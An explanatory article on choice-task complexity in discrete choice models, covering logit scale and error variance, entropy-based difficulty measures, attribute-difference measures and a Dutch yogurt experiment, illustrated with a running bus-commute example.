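# Choice-task complexity: entropy measures, error variance and changes of decision rule

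## Random utility, the logit model and the idea of a difficult choice

Choice-task complexity is the difficulty of a question in which a person has to pick one option from a set. Economists, marketers and transport planners use these questions to work out what people value, such as how much a commuter would pay for a faster journey or how far an angler would drive to reach a cleaner lake. They infer the values from the choices with a statistical model. The standard version of that model treats every question as equally hard, although people find some harder than others. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to measure that difficulty, find out how it affects the answers, and allow for it when estimating what people want.

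A choice task is a question that asks a person to pick one option from a set, called the choice set. An attribute is a feature that describes every option, such as price, and its possible values are called levels. A choice experiment gives people a series of choice tasks, and their answers are stated preference data. Choices made in real markets are revealed preference data. The choices behind the two kinds of data can be difficult in different ways. Swait and Adamowicz (1996), in *The Effect of Choice Environment and Task Demands on Consumer Behavior*, point out that real-market choice sets may be large and differ from person to person, whereas in a survey the researcher generally decides what goes into the set.

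In one of the simplest choice tasks, a survey asks commuters which of two buses they would take. Bus A costs $2 and takes 40 minutes, while Bus B costs $4 and takes 25 minutes.

### From utilities to probabilities

The random utility model splits the value of each option to a person into a part that the researcher can explain and a part that the researcher cannot:

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The first part, $V$, is the systematic utility, usually a weighted sum of the attributes. The weights (the taste weights, $\beta$) express how much each attribute counts. Suppose a dollar of fare has a weight of −0.5 and a minute of travel a weight of −0.05. Then bus A has a systematic utility of −0.5 × 2 − 0.05 × 40 = −3, and bus B has one of −3.25. The utility gap of 0.25 is small, so this task is fairly close to a tie.

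The second part, $\varepsilon$, is the error. It covers attributes that the researcher left out (A's stop is nearer home), differences in taste between commuters, and mistakes such as misreading a number. The researcher cannot tell these sources apart, which matters because only some of them are related to the difficulty of the choice.

The commuter picks A if $U_A$ is larger than $U_B$, that is, if $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is smaller than the utility gap $V_A - V_B$. To turn this into a probability the researcher has to say how the errors behave. In the logit model each error follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The errors are independent of one another, and they have the same variance for every option and every observation. That variance, as the textbook chapter *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives it, is

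$$\text{Var}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\pi^2}{6\mu^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the scale. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic curve, and for any number of options the probability of choosing option $i$ works out as

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\mu V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mu V_j}}$$

Scale and error variance run in opposite directions, so a large $\mu$ means little noise. For the two buses, with the taste weights held fixed:

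| Scale $\mu$ | Error variance | Share choosing bus A |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | very large | 50% |
| 0.5 | 6.58 | 53% |
| 1 | 1.64 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.016 | 92% |

The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides, *Multinomial logit*, give the two limits for the general case of $J$ options. As $\mu$ goes to zero, the probability of each option approaches $1/J$, whatever its utility. As $\mu$ goes to infinity, the probability of the option with the highest systematic utility approaches one.

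### Why the scale hides inside the taste weights

In the formula, the scale always multiplies $V$, and since $V$ is a weighted sum, it multiplies every taste weight. Commuters with weights of −0.5 and −0.05 and a scale of 1 will therefore produce the same choice probabilities as commuters with weights of −1 and −0.1 and a scale of 0.5, whichever set of buses they are shown. One data set identifies only the product $\mu\beta$, and more data of the same kind won't make it possible to separate $\mu$ from $\beta$.

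Researchers usually set $\mu$ to 1 and report the product as if it were the taste weights. This convention is harmless but easy to forget, and the slides warn that a parameter still exists even if the data cannot identify it. Swait and Louviere (1993), in a paper on the role of the scale parameter in multinomial logit models, complained that marketing researchers, who used these models widely, did not generally recognise that the unit of utility depends on the error variance. This matters when comparing two groups. Suppose the estimated weight on travel time is −0.05 in one city and −0.10 in another. Residents of the second city may care more about time relative to money, or their choices may contain less noise.

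A pure difference in scale moves all the weights "up or down in tandem" (*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*). Scale can therefore account for the whole difference if the fare weight has also doubled, but not if the fare weight is unchanged.

Ratios of weights do not depend on the scale. With the weights above, one minute less on the bus adds 0.05 to systematic utility and one extra dollar of fare subtracts 0.5. A commuter would therefore pay up to 0.05/0.5 dollars, or ten cents, to save a minute. This is the willingness to pay for time, and it comes to $6 an hour. If the researcher has actually estimated $\mu \times 0.05$ and $\mu \times 0.5$, the scale $\mu$ cancels and the ratio is unchanged. Much applied work requires little more than such ratios, which is one reason researchers could accept an unidentified scale for so long. Predicted market shares do depend on the scale. In the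 table, bus A's share ranges from half the passengers to nearly all of them, even though tastes are the same throughout.

The cancellation works when a change of scale applies equally to every choice task in the data, but scale could also differ from task to task. Davis, Burton and Kragt note that a researcher who assumes two groups share the same underlying preferences can estimate a difference in their error variance, and that such differences may come from the person or from the choice task, which is the concern here.

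### Why a constant error variance came into doubt

Suppose the choice is now between bus A and bus D, which costs $2.50 and takes 40 minutes. D has the same systematic utility as B, −3.25, so the logit formula with a constant scale of 1 gives A the same 56% share against D as against B. But D is the same ride as A for fifty cents more, so surely far fewer than 44% of commuters would choose it.

Swait and Adamowicz drew the same contrast in their 1996 paper. The task is easy when one option dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. When the person has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another, the task is harder, but the answer reveals more about their preferences.

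Some of the difference between the two bus tasks is unrelated to difficulty. Commuters who value time differently will split over A and B even if none of them is confused, and they will all prefer A to D. Still, the example makes it hard to believe that a single error variance fits every task.

Theoretical reasons for doubt were already on the table. The economist Ronald Heiner, in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), started from the gap between an agent's competence and the difficulty of the decisions that the agent faces. An agent who cannot reliably tell which situation she is in may do better by ignoring some of her options altogether. Heiner's criterion, the reliability condition, is that an action deserves a place in the repertoire only if the expected gain from taking it at the right time exceeds the expected loss from taking it at the wrong time. In symbols:

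$$p \, r \, g > (1-p) \, w \, l$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the situation is right for the action, $r$ and $w$ are the chances that the agent takes it in the right and in the wrong situation, and $g$ and $l$ are the gain and the loss. For example, a driver knows a detour that saves 20 minutes when the main road is closed, which happens one day in twenty, and adds 5 minutes otherwise. She takes it on 80% of the days when the road is closed, but also on 30% of ordinary days. Her expected gain is 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 minutes a day, and her expected loss is 0.95 × 0.3 × 5, or about 1.4 minutes, so she would do better never to take the detour. If she took it on only 10% of ordinary days, the loss would fall to about half a minute and the detour would be worth keeping.

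Heiner's main point was that the driver who gives up the detour is easier to predict than one who tries to respond to every sign of trouble. In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, a survey of economic models of limited rationality, Conlisk (1996) quotes Heiner's conclusion that the regularities economists explain by optimisation "would disappear if agents could actually maximize".

Choice modellers drew a slightly different idea from Heiner. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, cite him for the idea that agents cannot decipher complex situations, so they make seemingly sub-optimal decisions and fall back on simplified strategies. They also credit him with the prediction that complex choices have a higher error variance. These two ideas seem to conflict, since a person who follows a simple rule ought to choose more regularly. One possible explanation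 is that the extra variance comes from the researcher's model. If a researcher fits a weighted sum of attributes to choices made by a rule of thumb, the sum will fail to explain many of them, and the failures will end up in the error term. Mazzotta and Opaluch (1995), in *Decision Making When Choices Are Complex*, set out to test Heiner's hypothesis and also considered how such rules of thumb would affect a model's estimated coefficients.

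The second theoretical source connects to the logit much more directly. De Palma, Myers and Papageorgiou (1994), in *Rational Choice under an Imperfect Ability to Choose*, describe an individual who cannot compare all feasible allocations at once. He adjusts his current allocation step by step towards higher utility, making errors in inverse proportion to his ability to choose. *Imperfect Public Choice* (de Palma, Myers and Papageorgiou, 2022) applies the framework to governments and explains each step. The agent perceives the true gain from every alternative plus an error, and takes the alternative with the largest perceived gain. The error is a random Gumbel term divided by the agent's ability. This yields the logit formula, with ability in place of $\mu$.

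So the algebra is unchanged and the interpretation is new. The scale, which had been a nuisance parameter that everyone set to 1, becomes a trait of the person who chooses. With zero ability all the options are equally likely, whatever their true values, and with perfect ability the best one wins for certain. In between, two people with identical tastes can choose quite differently because one of them is worse at telling the options apart. (The equal probabilities at zero ability depend on errors that favour no option in particular. In their 2022 paper de Palma and colleagues also try errors that lean towards one alternative, and then an agent without any ability drifts that way.)

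The framework also implies that the benefit of a little more ability is proportional to the variance of the options' true values, weighted by the choice probabilities. For a choice between two options, this variance is $P_A P_B$ times the square of the utility gap. In the first bus task, at a scale of 1, it is about 0.015. With a utility gap of 1, it would be about 0.197, some thirteen times as much. A near tie is hard to get right, but a mistake loses little utility, so a sensible person might not try very hard.

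Swait and Adamowicz built on this in 1999. In their model, a person has limited mental effort and uses it where it is most worthwhile, so choosing a dinner entrée may get more thought than choosing a cola. Ability to choose rises with effort and falls with the complexity of the task, which they measured by entropy. Scale therefore depends on the task as well as the person.

### Noise or a different rule

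Everything so far leaves open what difficulty does inside the choice. There are two accounts.

On the noise-only account, difficulty changes the scale but not the taste weights or the decision rule. Swait and Adamowicz make this assumption in their 1996 paper, where task conditions affect utilities only through the error. Suppose the bus survey replaces the travel times with a timetable, so that commuters have to work out the minutes themselves. A minute is still worth ten cents to them, but they get the sums wrong more often. The scale drops from 1 to 0.5, and the share choosing A falls from 56% to 53%. If the scale kept falling, A's share would approach 50% but not drop below it. The account also doesn't require every increase in difficulty to add noise. Swait and Adamowicz expected people to respond to moderate difficulty with more effort, so that the error variance would fall before it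 rose.

On the rule-change account, difficulty changes which attributes people consider or how they combine them. Conlisk describes one candidate, the psychologist Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972). A person who uses it picks an aspect at random, rejects the options that fail on it, and repeats this with other aspects until one option is left. A commuter who finds the timetable too hard to work through might start with the fare, rule out anything above $3, and take bus A, however fast bus B is. She has given up a compensatory rule, under which a good level of one attribute can make up for a bad level of another. If most commuters did the same, A's share would go up, and the choices would look more consistent than before. If most of them started with travel time and ruled out anything over half an hour, most would take B.

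A person could do both, switching to a cruder rule and applying it carelessly. In 1996, Swait and Adamowicz asked whether a harder trade-off between two options would increase the noise, and whether it would lead respondents to use different strategies. They then built a model with a term for the noise.

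## Entropy of predicted choice probabilities as a measure of difficulty

To make the noise in a choice model depend on difficulty, a researcher needs a number for the difficulty of each choice task. Swait and Adamowicz took theirs from information theory, in which entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. The outcome here is the option that a person picks. Suppose a model predicts a probability $p_i$ for each of the $J$ options. The entropy of the choice task is then

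$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{J} p_i \ln p_i$$

where an option with zero probability adds nothing to the sum.

A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive and no term in the sum can be negative. $H$ is therefore at least zero, and it equals zero only when one option is certain to win. To find the upper limit, subtract $\ln J$ and use the fact that $\ln x$ never exceeds $x - 1$:

$$H - \ln J = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{1}{J p_i} \le \sum_i p_i \left( \frac{1}{J p_i} - 1 \right) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

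Entropy ranges from 0, when one option is certain to be chosen, to $\ln J$, which it reaches only when all $J$ options are equally likely ($p_i = 1/J$).

| Predicted probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.673 |
| 0.56 / 0.44 (bus A against bus B) | 0.685 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.77 / 0.115 / 0.115 | 0.699 |
| three options at 1/3 each | 1.099 |

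For the second row, the sum is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303. Entropy changes little near a tie. A 60/40 split has 97% of the entropy of a 50/50 split, so the measure separates easy tasks from close ones much better than it separates close ones from each other.

Entropy also rises with the number of options. *Effect of choice complexity on design efficiency in conjoint choice experiments* (Danthurebandara, Yu and Vandebroek) compares the toss of a fair coin with the roll of a die, whose six equally likely outcomes give an entropy of 1.792. The paper also plots entropy for sets of 2, 3 and 20 options as one option becomes more popular and the others share the remaining probability equally. When half of all people choose the favourite among 20 options, entropy is still 2.165, about three times the maximum for a two-option task.

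### One number instead of several

Swait and Adamowicz argued in 1999 against entering the numbers of options and attributes into the model separately as an alternative to entropy. More of either makes a task harder, but separate counts and their interactions add many parameters and lose the simplicity of a single index. These variables also tend to move together in the data, which makes their effects hard to tell apart.

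They also considered measuring how far apart the options are by adding up their differences on each attribute. This total may not reflect how many options there are, and it requires a common unit for dollars and minutes. Entropy uses taste weights to convert both into utility, so the comparison between dollars and minutes still depends on the choice of weights.

The number of attributes affects entropy only if it changes the predicted choice probabilities. If the bus survey added seat width and both buses had the same seats, commuters would have more to read, but the utility gap and the entropy would stay the same. Adding a third bus so slow and expensive that nobody would take it would also leave the entropy unchanged. Entropy is therefore an incomplete measure of the work of reading a question.

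In the table, entropy is also slightly higher for three options with a 77% favourite than for two options in an exact tie, but it is hard to believe that the first task is more difficult. Atzori, Pellegrini and colleagues (2021), in *Response-times and subjective complexity of food choices*, divide entropy by its maximum, $\ln J$, so that it always runs from 0 to 1. On this scale, the two tasks score 0.64 and 1. All the tasks in their survey had three options, so the division only changed the units. In data where the number of options varies, it would remove the direct effect of that number, which was one of the reasons to use entropy.

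Data sets differ widely in how much of the possible entropy range they cover. Swait and Adamowicz's 1996 paper used data on moose hunters in Alberta who had both answered a survey and kept logs of their real trips. The survey tasks had three options and entropies between 0.117 and 1.088. Entropies for the real trips ranged from 0.007 to 2.565, with the higher maximum possible because some hunters knew as many as 13 sites ($\ln 13$ is 2.565). The canoeing trips in Swait and Adamowicz's 1999 paper involved five sites, and their entropies ranged only from 1.037 to 1.318 out of a possible 1.609, so that data set has no easy choices to compare with the hard ones.

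### Where the probabilities come from

The entropy formula requires choice probabilities, which the researcher is running the survey to learn. Swait and Adamowicz admitted that if they had known the true probabilities, they wouldn't have needed a model. Because they didn't, they needed a rough set of taste weights to start from.

Swait and Adamowicz (1997), in *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, list four ways to set the attribute weights needed to predict choice probabilities. The researcher can weight all attributes equally, rely on her own experience and economic theory, borrow estimates from a similar study, or run a pilot survey. Swait and Adamowicz chose equal weights, which they call a "flat prior". They gave each attribute the sign that theory or experience suggests (negative for price, positive for quality) and left out interactions between attributes. The logit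 formula then converts the weighted sums into probabilities.

If fares in the bus survey run from $2 to $4 and times from 25 to 40 minutes, and each attribute is scored from −1 at its worst level to +1 at its best, then Bus A, the cheapest and slowest, has a total of 0. Bus B, the fastest and most expensive, also has a total of 0. The flat prior therefore predicts an exact tie, with an entropy of 0.693. The taste weights used earlier, which value a minute at ten cents, give an entropy of 0.685, so using the flat prior instead makes little difference here.

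But suppose these commuters would actually pay 40 cents to save a minute. With the fare weight still at −0.5, the time weight is −0.2, the utility gap is 2 in favour of bus B, and 88% of commuters take it. The entropy is then 0.365, while the flat prior still gives 0.693.

The case for equal weights rests on *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). Dawes tested how well graduate students' test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their undergraduate college predicted their teachers' later ratings of them. An equally weighted sum of the three standardised predictors had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. Weights fitted to the data gave a correlation of 0.38 when tested on students outside the fitting sample. The admissions committee's own judgements gave 0.19, although this comparison was available for only 23 of the 111 students.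 Dawes explained that people are good at picking the right predictors and knowing which way each one points, but bad at combining them. Fitted weights are unstable unless there are some 15 or 20 observations for each predictor.

A choice experiment meets some of Dawes's conditions, since the researcher picks the attributes and usually knows the signs of their effects. But Dawes was predicting a numerical score and judged his predictions by correlation. Doubling all the weights leaves a correlation unchanged, so he never had to decide how large they should be, whereas entropy depends on their size. For example, a traveller might choose between a bus that is best on both fare and time and one that is worst on both. If each attribute is coded from −1 to +1, the utility gap is 4 and the entropy is 0.09. If each is coded from 0 to 1, the gap is 2 and the entropy is 0.37. Both schemes weight the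 attributes equally, and nothing in Dawes's results favours one over the other.

Swait and Adamowicz checked whether better weights would help. For two of their six data sets, they estimated taste weights with the flat prior, used those estimates to recompute the entropies, estimated the weights again, and repeated the last two steps until the estimates stopped changing. The log likelihood, which measures how well a model fits, improved by 0.1% in one data set and 0.2% in the other. They called these improvements very small and kept the flat prior, but acknowledged that the testing was limited.

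In one of the campsite surveys in Swait and Adamowicz's 1999 paper, adding entropy to the model improved the log likelihood by only about 0.1%, but the improvement was statistically significant. Since the whole effect of entropy can be that small, a gain of the same size from better weights isn't obviously negligible.

By 1999 they had dropped the flat prior and computed entropy from the taste weights that the model was estimating. This avoids the guess, but it assumes that people know their own tastes. It is also circular, because the weights now affect both the systematic utility and the noise.

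Calculating entropy requires preference weights, but a researcher designing a survey has no answers yet from which to estimate them. Danthurebandara and colleagues handled this by averaging over 2,000 random draws from a distribution of plausible weights. In their simulations, the resulting designs were at least as efficient as designs that ignored complexity, even when the assumed average weights were somewhat wrong. The designs were more sensitive to a wrong assumption about how widely the weights varied. The simulations assumed that entropy drives the noise in choices, so they are not evidence that entropy measures difficulty.

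### Adding entropy up over a sequence

Most choice experiments ask each person between 8 and 16 questions, and the tenth may be harder than the first simply because nine came before it. Swait and Adamowicz use cumulative entropy as a proxy for this burden. For the task in position $r$ it is the total entropy of all the earlier tasks:

$$\psi_r = \sum_{s=1}^{r-1} H_s, \qquad \psi_1 = 0$$

If a commuter's first three tasks have entropies of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, she arrives at the fourth with a cumulative entropy of 1.4.

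Swait and Adamowicz point out that the sum of the answers' entropies is the joint uncertainty of the series if the answers are independent. One person's answers usually aren't independent from the researcher's point of view. A commuter who has paid extra for the faster bus three times will probably do it again, so her fourth answer is less uncertain than its own entropy suggests, and the sum overstates the uncertainty of the series.

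Cumulative entropy has other problems as a measure of tiredness. Ten questions with obvious answers add almost nothing to it, though a respondent still has to read them. It can also be hard to distinguish from the number of questions answered. In a survey about frozen orange juice, Swait and Adamowicz gave each person one of eight sets of 16 tasks, and cumulative entropy grew at nearly the same pace in all eight, reaching about 8 at the halfway point. This is good survey design because nobody got an unusually hard set, but it means that anything that changes with cumulative entropy in those data could equally be changing with the number of questions answered.

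Respondents also gain practice as they tire. Atzori and colleagues found that each task took about 8% less time than the one before. They attributed this to learning, though people who have stopped paying attention also speed up.

### Whose uncertainty?

Swait and Adamowicz described entropy as an index of what a task demands, not as an assumption about how consumers behave. However, the formula measures the researcher's uncertainty about the answer. A researcher who gives bus A a 56% chance is quite uncertain about what the next commuter will do, but that commuter may live next to A's stop, which the survey didn't ask about, and choose A immediately.

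Choosing unpredictably is different from finding a choice difficult, even for one person whose choice probabilities are known exactly. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who isn't sure which of two options is better, receives some information and takes the one with the higher expected utility. It compares three measures of difficulty: how well the person can expect to do, how random her choices are, and how confident she is of having picked the better option. In general, how two situations rank on any two of these measures doesn't determine how they rank on the third.

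A person's choices can become harder to predict when she understands her situation better. Suppose bus A is the better choice on 70% of mornings and bus B is better on the rest, when there is a jam on A's route. A commuter with no traffic news does best to take A every day. Her choices have zero entropy, and she is right 70% of the time. If she gets a traffic report that is correct on 80% of mornings, whether or not there is a jam, she does best to follow it and is right 80% of the time. But in any given state of the road she now takes the wrong bus one time in five, so the entropy of her choice rises from 0 to 0.5.

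Chambers and colleagues also give conditions under which the three measures agree. Roughly, better information has to make the right choice more likely whichever option is better. Some familiar models, including logit, can satisfy this condition. The traffic report doesn't meet it, because it makes the commuter more likely to take the wrong bus on clear mornings. Chambers and colleagues also keep the two options fixed and change only the information, whereas a researcher who compares entropies across a survey is usually comparing different options as well.

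Response times provide some direct evidence that people find high-entropy tasks harder. Atzori and colleagues timed 2,855 people in Italy, Germany and the UK as each made ten choices between two kinds of hot-dog sausage, with the option of buying neither. In the UK and Germany, a task at the top of the entropy range took about 24% longer than one at the bottom, and in Italy about 12% longer. The median task took 12.5 seconds, so a 24% increase is about three seconds. Age made a bigger difference than the full range of entropy, with people over 65 taking 47% longer than people under 35. Response time is only a rough guide to effort, because a slow respondent may be thinking hard or doing something else.

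*Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* instead asked respondents to a survey on health risks to rate the difficulty of each choice they made. The usual complexity measures didn't fully explain the ratings, which also depended on limits to the respondents' cognitive resources. Together with the response times, this suggests that entropy is related to the difficulty people experience, but far from equivalent to it.

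### Disagreement and indecision

Entropy can also overstate difficulty when the probabilities describe a group, since commuters can split between two buses without any of them being in doubt. If half always take bus A and the other half always take bus B, the entropy is 0.693, the maximum, the same as if every commuter were undecided.

Most groups will be somewhere in between, and the entropy of the group's shares then splits exactly into two parts:

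$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n)}_{\text{indecision within people}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sum_i p_{ni} \ln \frac{p_{ni}}{\bar p_i}}_{\text{disagreement between people}}$$

Here $p_n$ stands for the choice probabilities of person $n$, and $\bar p$ for their average over all $N$ people. If half the commuters take bus A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, the total entropy is again 0.693, of which 0.325 comes from indecision and 0.368 from disagreement. Only the indecision part could plausibly measure difficulty, and it can't be calculated from the choice shares alone.

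Observed choices often violate the standard logit's rule that choice probabilities depend only on the utility gap, and one explanation is that some pairs are harder to compare than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that pooling people with different tastes can produce the same violations. In data from two earlier experiments, differences in taste explained the violations well without any role for difficulty. Some people may still have found the comparisons hard, but this result makes pooled choice shares poor evidence that they did.

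The natural remedy is to compute entropy separately for each person, as Atzori and colleagues did. They used a mixed logit, a model in which taste weights vary across the population, and estimated each respondent's weights from that person's choices. Each person made only ten choices, so these estimates are rough. Atzori and colleagues averaged each person's plausible weights and then computed the entropy. Computing the entropy for each plausible set of weights and then averaging gives a different answer, and they left open which method is better.

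Even if we knew one commuter's weights perfectly, entropy would not be enough to measure how difficult her choices are. The choice between bus A and bus D, which is identical except for its higher fare, has the same entropy as the choice between A and B, but it doesn't require her to weigh money against time.

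## Measures built from attribute differences and their spread

Looking directly at the attributes shows that choosing between buses A and B involves a trade-off, while choosing between A and D doesn't. Several researchers have built complexity measures from attribute differences, but there is little agreement on which differences matter. Contu writes in a doctoral thesis on choice experiments that task complexity has no common definition.

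### Counting the differences

The simplest measure is the number of attributes on which the options differ, which is two for A and B and one for A and D. Mazzotta and Opaluch used this count to test Heiner's hypothesis, using choices about waste disposal in Rhode Island. They found strong support for a gap between people's competence and the difficulty of their decisions, and some evidence that people used rules of thumb, possibly several at once. They also found that complexity could matter a good deal for welfare analysis, in which economists estimate how much people gain or lose from a change.

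A researcher can count attribute differences before running the survey, without any taste weights. But the count can be high even when the choice is easy. A bus that is more expensive, slower and more crowded than A differs from it on three attributes, yet nobody would hesitate between them. Counting trade-offs avoids this problem, because choosing between A and a bus that is worse in every way involves no trade-offs. Danthurebandara and colleagues credit this measure to Severin, who used it in 2000.

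Sándor and Franses (2009), in *Consumer Price Evaluations through Choice Experiments*, combined the number of trade-offs with two other measures, one of which concerned how the survey stated prices. Respondents chose between mobile phones, some with discounted prices, and the discounts made choices significantly less consistent. Stating a $4 fare as "$5 less 20%" changes neither the attribute differences nor the entropy, but the commuter has to calculate the fare, and a measure computed from the attribute levels alone leaves out that extra work.

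### The size of the differences

A count also gives a fare difference of fifty cents the same weight as one of five dollars. Dellaert, Brazell and Louviere (1999), in *The Effect of Attribute Variation on Consumer Choice Consistency*, argued that larger differences make a choice harder even if the options stay equally far apart in average utility. Suppose bus E costs $5 and takes 15 minutes. With the usual taste weights, its systematic utility is −3.25, the same as B's. But a commuter choosing between A and E must weigh three dollars against 25 minutes, instead of two dollars against 15 minutes when choosing between A and B. They hypothesize that the error variance will be higher for A and E than for A and B.

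Dellaert and colleagues tested this with prices. Choices became less consistent as the price differences between options grew and as the general price level rose.

Both results have explanations that don't involve difficulty. First, people differ in how much they care about money. If the fare weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 across commuters, this alone gives the utility gap a standard deviation of 0.4 between A and B, and 0.6 between A and E. In a model with a single fare weight, this variation becomes part of the error, so the estimated noise will be larger for the choice between A and E. The price-level result could arise because people may judge price differences as percentages. Two dollars would then count for less between fares of $12 and $14 than between fares of $2 and $4, which could appear as a lower scale in a model with one fixed weight per dollar.

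### Spread within an option

In *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, DeShazo and Fermo (2002) let the scale of a logit depend on five measures at once: the number of options, the number of attributes, the variance of attribute levels across options, and two measures of spread within options. Their work was on nature reserves and tourism in Guatemala and Costa Rica.

To compute the spread within an option, take its levels $x_{j1}, \dots, x_{jK}$ on the $K$ attributes, with mean $\bar{x}_j$, and find their standard deviation:

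$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(x_{jk}-\bar{x}_j)^2}$$

The complexity measures are the mean of these standard deviations over the $J$ options, and their dispersion around that mean:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_j, \qquad d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(s_j-\bar{s})^2}$$

For example, suppose the survey adds a comfort attribute and a middling option, bus C, and the researcher scores every attribute from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

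| Bus | Fare | Time | Comfort | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.82 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.94 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The mean standard deviation is 0.59 and the dispersion is 0.42. Bus B is good in some ways and bad in others, so it is harder to sum up than C, which is average throughout. A high mean indicates that the set has many mixed options like B, while a high dispersion indicates that some options are much more mixed than others.

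The scores matter because raw levels have no common unit. With a fare of 2 dollars and a time of 40 minutes, bus A's two levels have a standard deviation of 19. If the researcher writes the time in hours, the standard deviation drops to 0.67. Scoring from 1 to 3 avoids this problem by assuming that the full range of fares is as important as the full range of times.

Even then, the direction of the scores matters. Suppose the researcher scores fare from 1 for the cheapest to 3 for the most expensive, and leaves the time and comfort scores unchanged. Bus B now scores 3 on everything, so its standard deviation is zero, and the mean for the set falls from 0.59 to 0.16. In a logit, the fare weight would change sign and the predicted choices would stay the same. The complexity measure has no weight that can adjust in this way, so the researcher should at least score every attribute in the same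 direction.

A deeper problem is that the mean standard deviation can be high when the choice is trivial. For example, two buses might score 3, 1, 2 and 3, 1, 1. Both are cheap and slow, and the only difference is that the first is more comfortable. Their mean standard deviation is 0.88, higher than for the set of three buses. Spread within an option makes a choice hard only if the options are good and bad at different things, which a measure calculated separately for each option cannot capture.

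### Comparing one attribute at a time

In *The Cost of Thinking* (1980), the marketing scholar Steven Shugan models a shopper who compares two products by picking attributes in random order and looking at how much utility each product gets from them. She stops when she is confident enough that a full comparison would favour the product that is ahead so far. In the model, a choice is more complex when she has to look at more attributes.

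This is much like deciding how large a sample to take. The shopper wants to know the sign of the average difference between the products. If the differences vary a lot from attribute to attribute, a few of them can easily mislead her, and if the average is close to zero, she needs a precise estimate. By the usual sampling argument, the number of attributes she needs is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\text{variance of the attribute differences}}{(\text{mean of the attribute differences})^2}$$

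Bus A beats bus B by 1 unit of utility on fare and loses by 0.75 on time. The mean difference is 0.125, the variance is 0.766, and the ratio is 49. Against bus D, A wins by 0.25 on fare and ties on time. The mean is again 0.125 but the variance is only 0.016, and the ratio is 1. (A commuter with two attributes to consider would just look at both, so nobody should take the 49 literally.)

Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001), in *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, turned the model into three measures. The variance of a difference equals the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so they entered these parts separately. Writing $V_{jk}$ for the utility that option $j$ gets from attribute $k$, and $m_j$ for the average of these utilities over the attributes, the measures for options 1 and 2 are

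$$\text{VAR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (V_{1k}-m_1)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (V_{2k}-m_2)^2$$

$$\text{COV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (V_{1k}-m_1)(V_{2k}-m_2)$$

$$\text{DIF} = |V_1 - V_2|$$

In Shugan's model, a choice gets harder as VAR rises and easier as COV or DIF rises. VAR is similar to DeShazo and Fermo's measure of spread within options, but it uses the utilities of the attribute levels instead of the levels themselves. COV is high when the options are strong and weak on the same attributes. DIF is the difference in utility between the options.

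| | A against B | A against D |
|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| COV | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| DIF | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Covariance alone separates these two pairs. Using utilities also puts dollars and minutes into a common unit, but it requires taste weights, as entropy does.

It doesn't remove the dependence on coding. If the researcher counts only the minutes beyond 25, bus B's time becomes zero and A's becomes 15. This shifts every bus's utility by the same amount, so it changes no choice. But for A and B, VAR rises from 0.39 to 1.02 and COV goes from −0.19 to 0.125, so the buses now appear to be good and bad at the same things. Only the combination VAR − 2COV, the variance of the differences, is unchanged at 0.77, which is a good reason to prefer it to VAR or COV alone.

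With more than two options, the researcher must also decide which pairs to measure. Conlon (2001), in his doctoral thesis *Consumer Rationality in Choice*, notes that a shopper needs only $J-1$ comparisons to find the best of $J$ products, and that the researcher can't see which ones she makes. He used the two most attractive products, reasoning that everyone should compare those. Averaging or summing over all pairs gave similar results.

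### An experiment with yogurt

Conlon and colleagues tested these measures on 909 yogurt consumers from a Dutch panel. Everyone first answered eight choice tasks, each offering two yogurts and the option of taking neither. The yogurts differed in up to seven attributes, such as price, fat and fruit content. Participants then answered eight more tasks in one of six versions. One version had only three attributes, and others had more yogurts or a wider range of levels. In the wide version, for instance, fat content was 0.5% or 7.5% instead of 0.5% or 3.5%.

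Conlon and colleagues measured the work of reading a question by counting the fewest elementary mental steps, such as reading a level or adding two numbers, needed to find the best yogurt for certain. The total is three steps for each attribute of each yogurt, minus one, so two yogurts with seven attributes each take 41 steps.

They fitted a mixed logit with a separate scale for each of the 56 choice sets. It fitted far better than a model with a single scale (a chi-squared of 389 on 55 degrees of freedom). These are the averages of the scale estimates over the eight sets in each version:

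| Version of the second half | Yogurts | Attributes | Mental steps | Average scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first half | 2 | 7 | 41 | 1.08 |
| Fewer attributes | 2 | 3 | 17 | 1.53 |
| One dominated yogurt added | 3 | 7 | 62 | 1.58 |
| Two yogurts added | 4 | 7 | 83 | 1.58 |
| Four yogurts added | 6 | 7 | 125 | 1.45 |
| Wider range of levels | 2 | 7 | 41 | 0.85 |

The first half also averaged 1.08, so there is no sign that practice or tiredness changed the noise.

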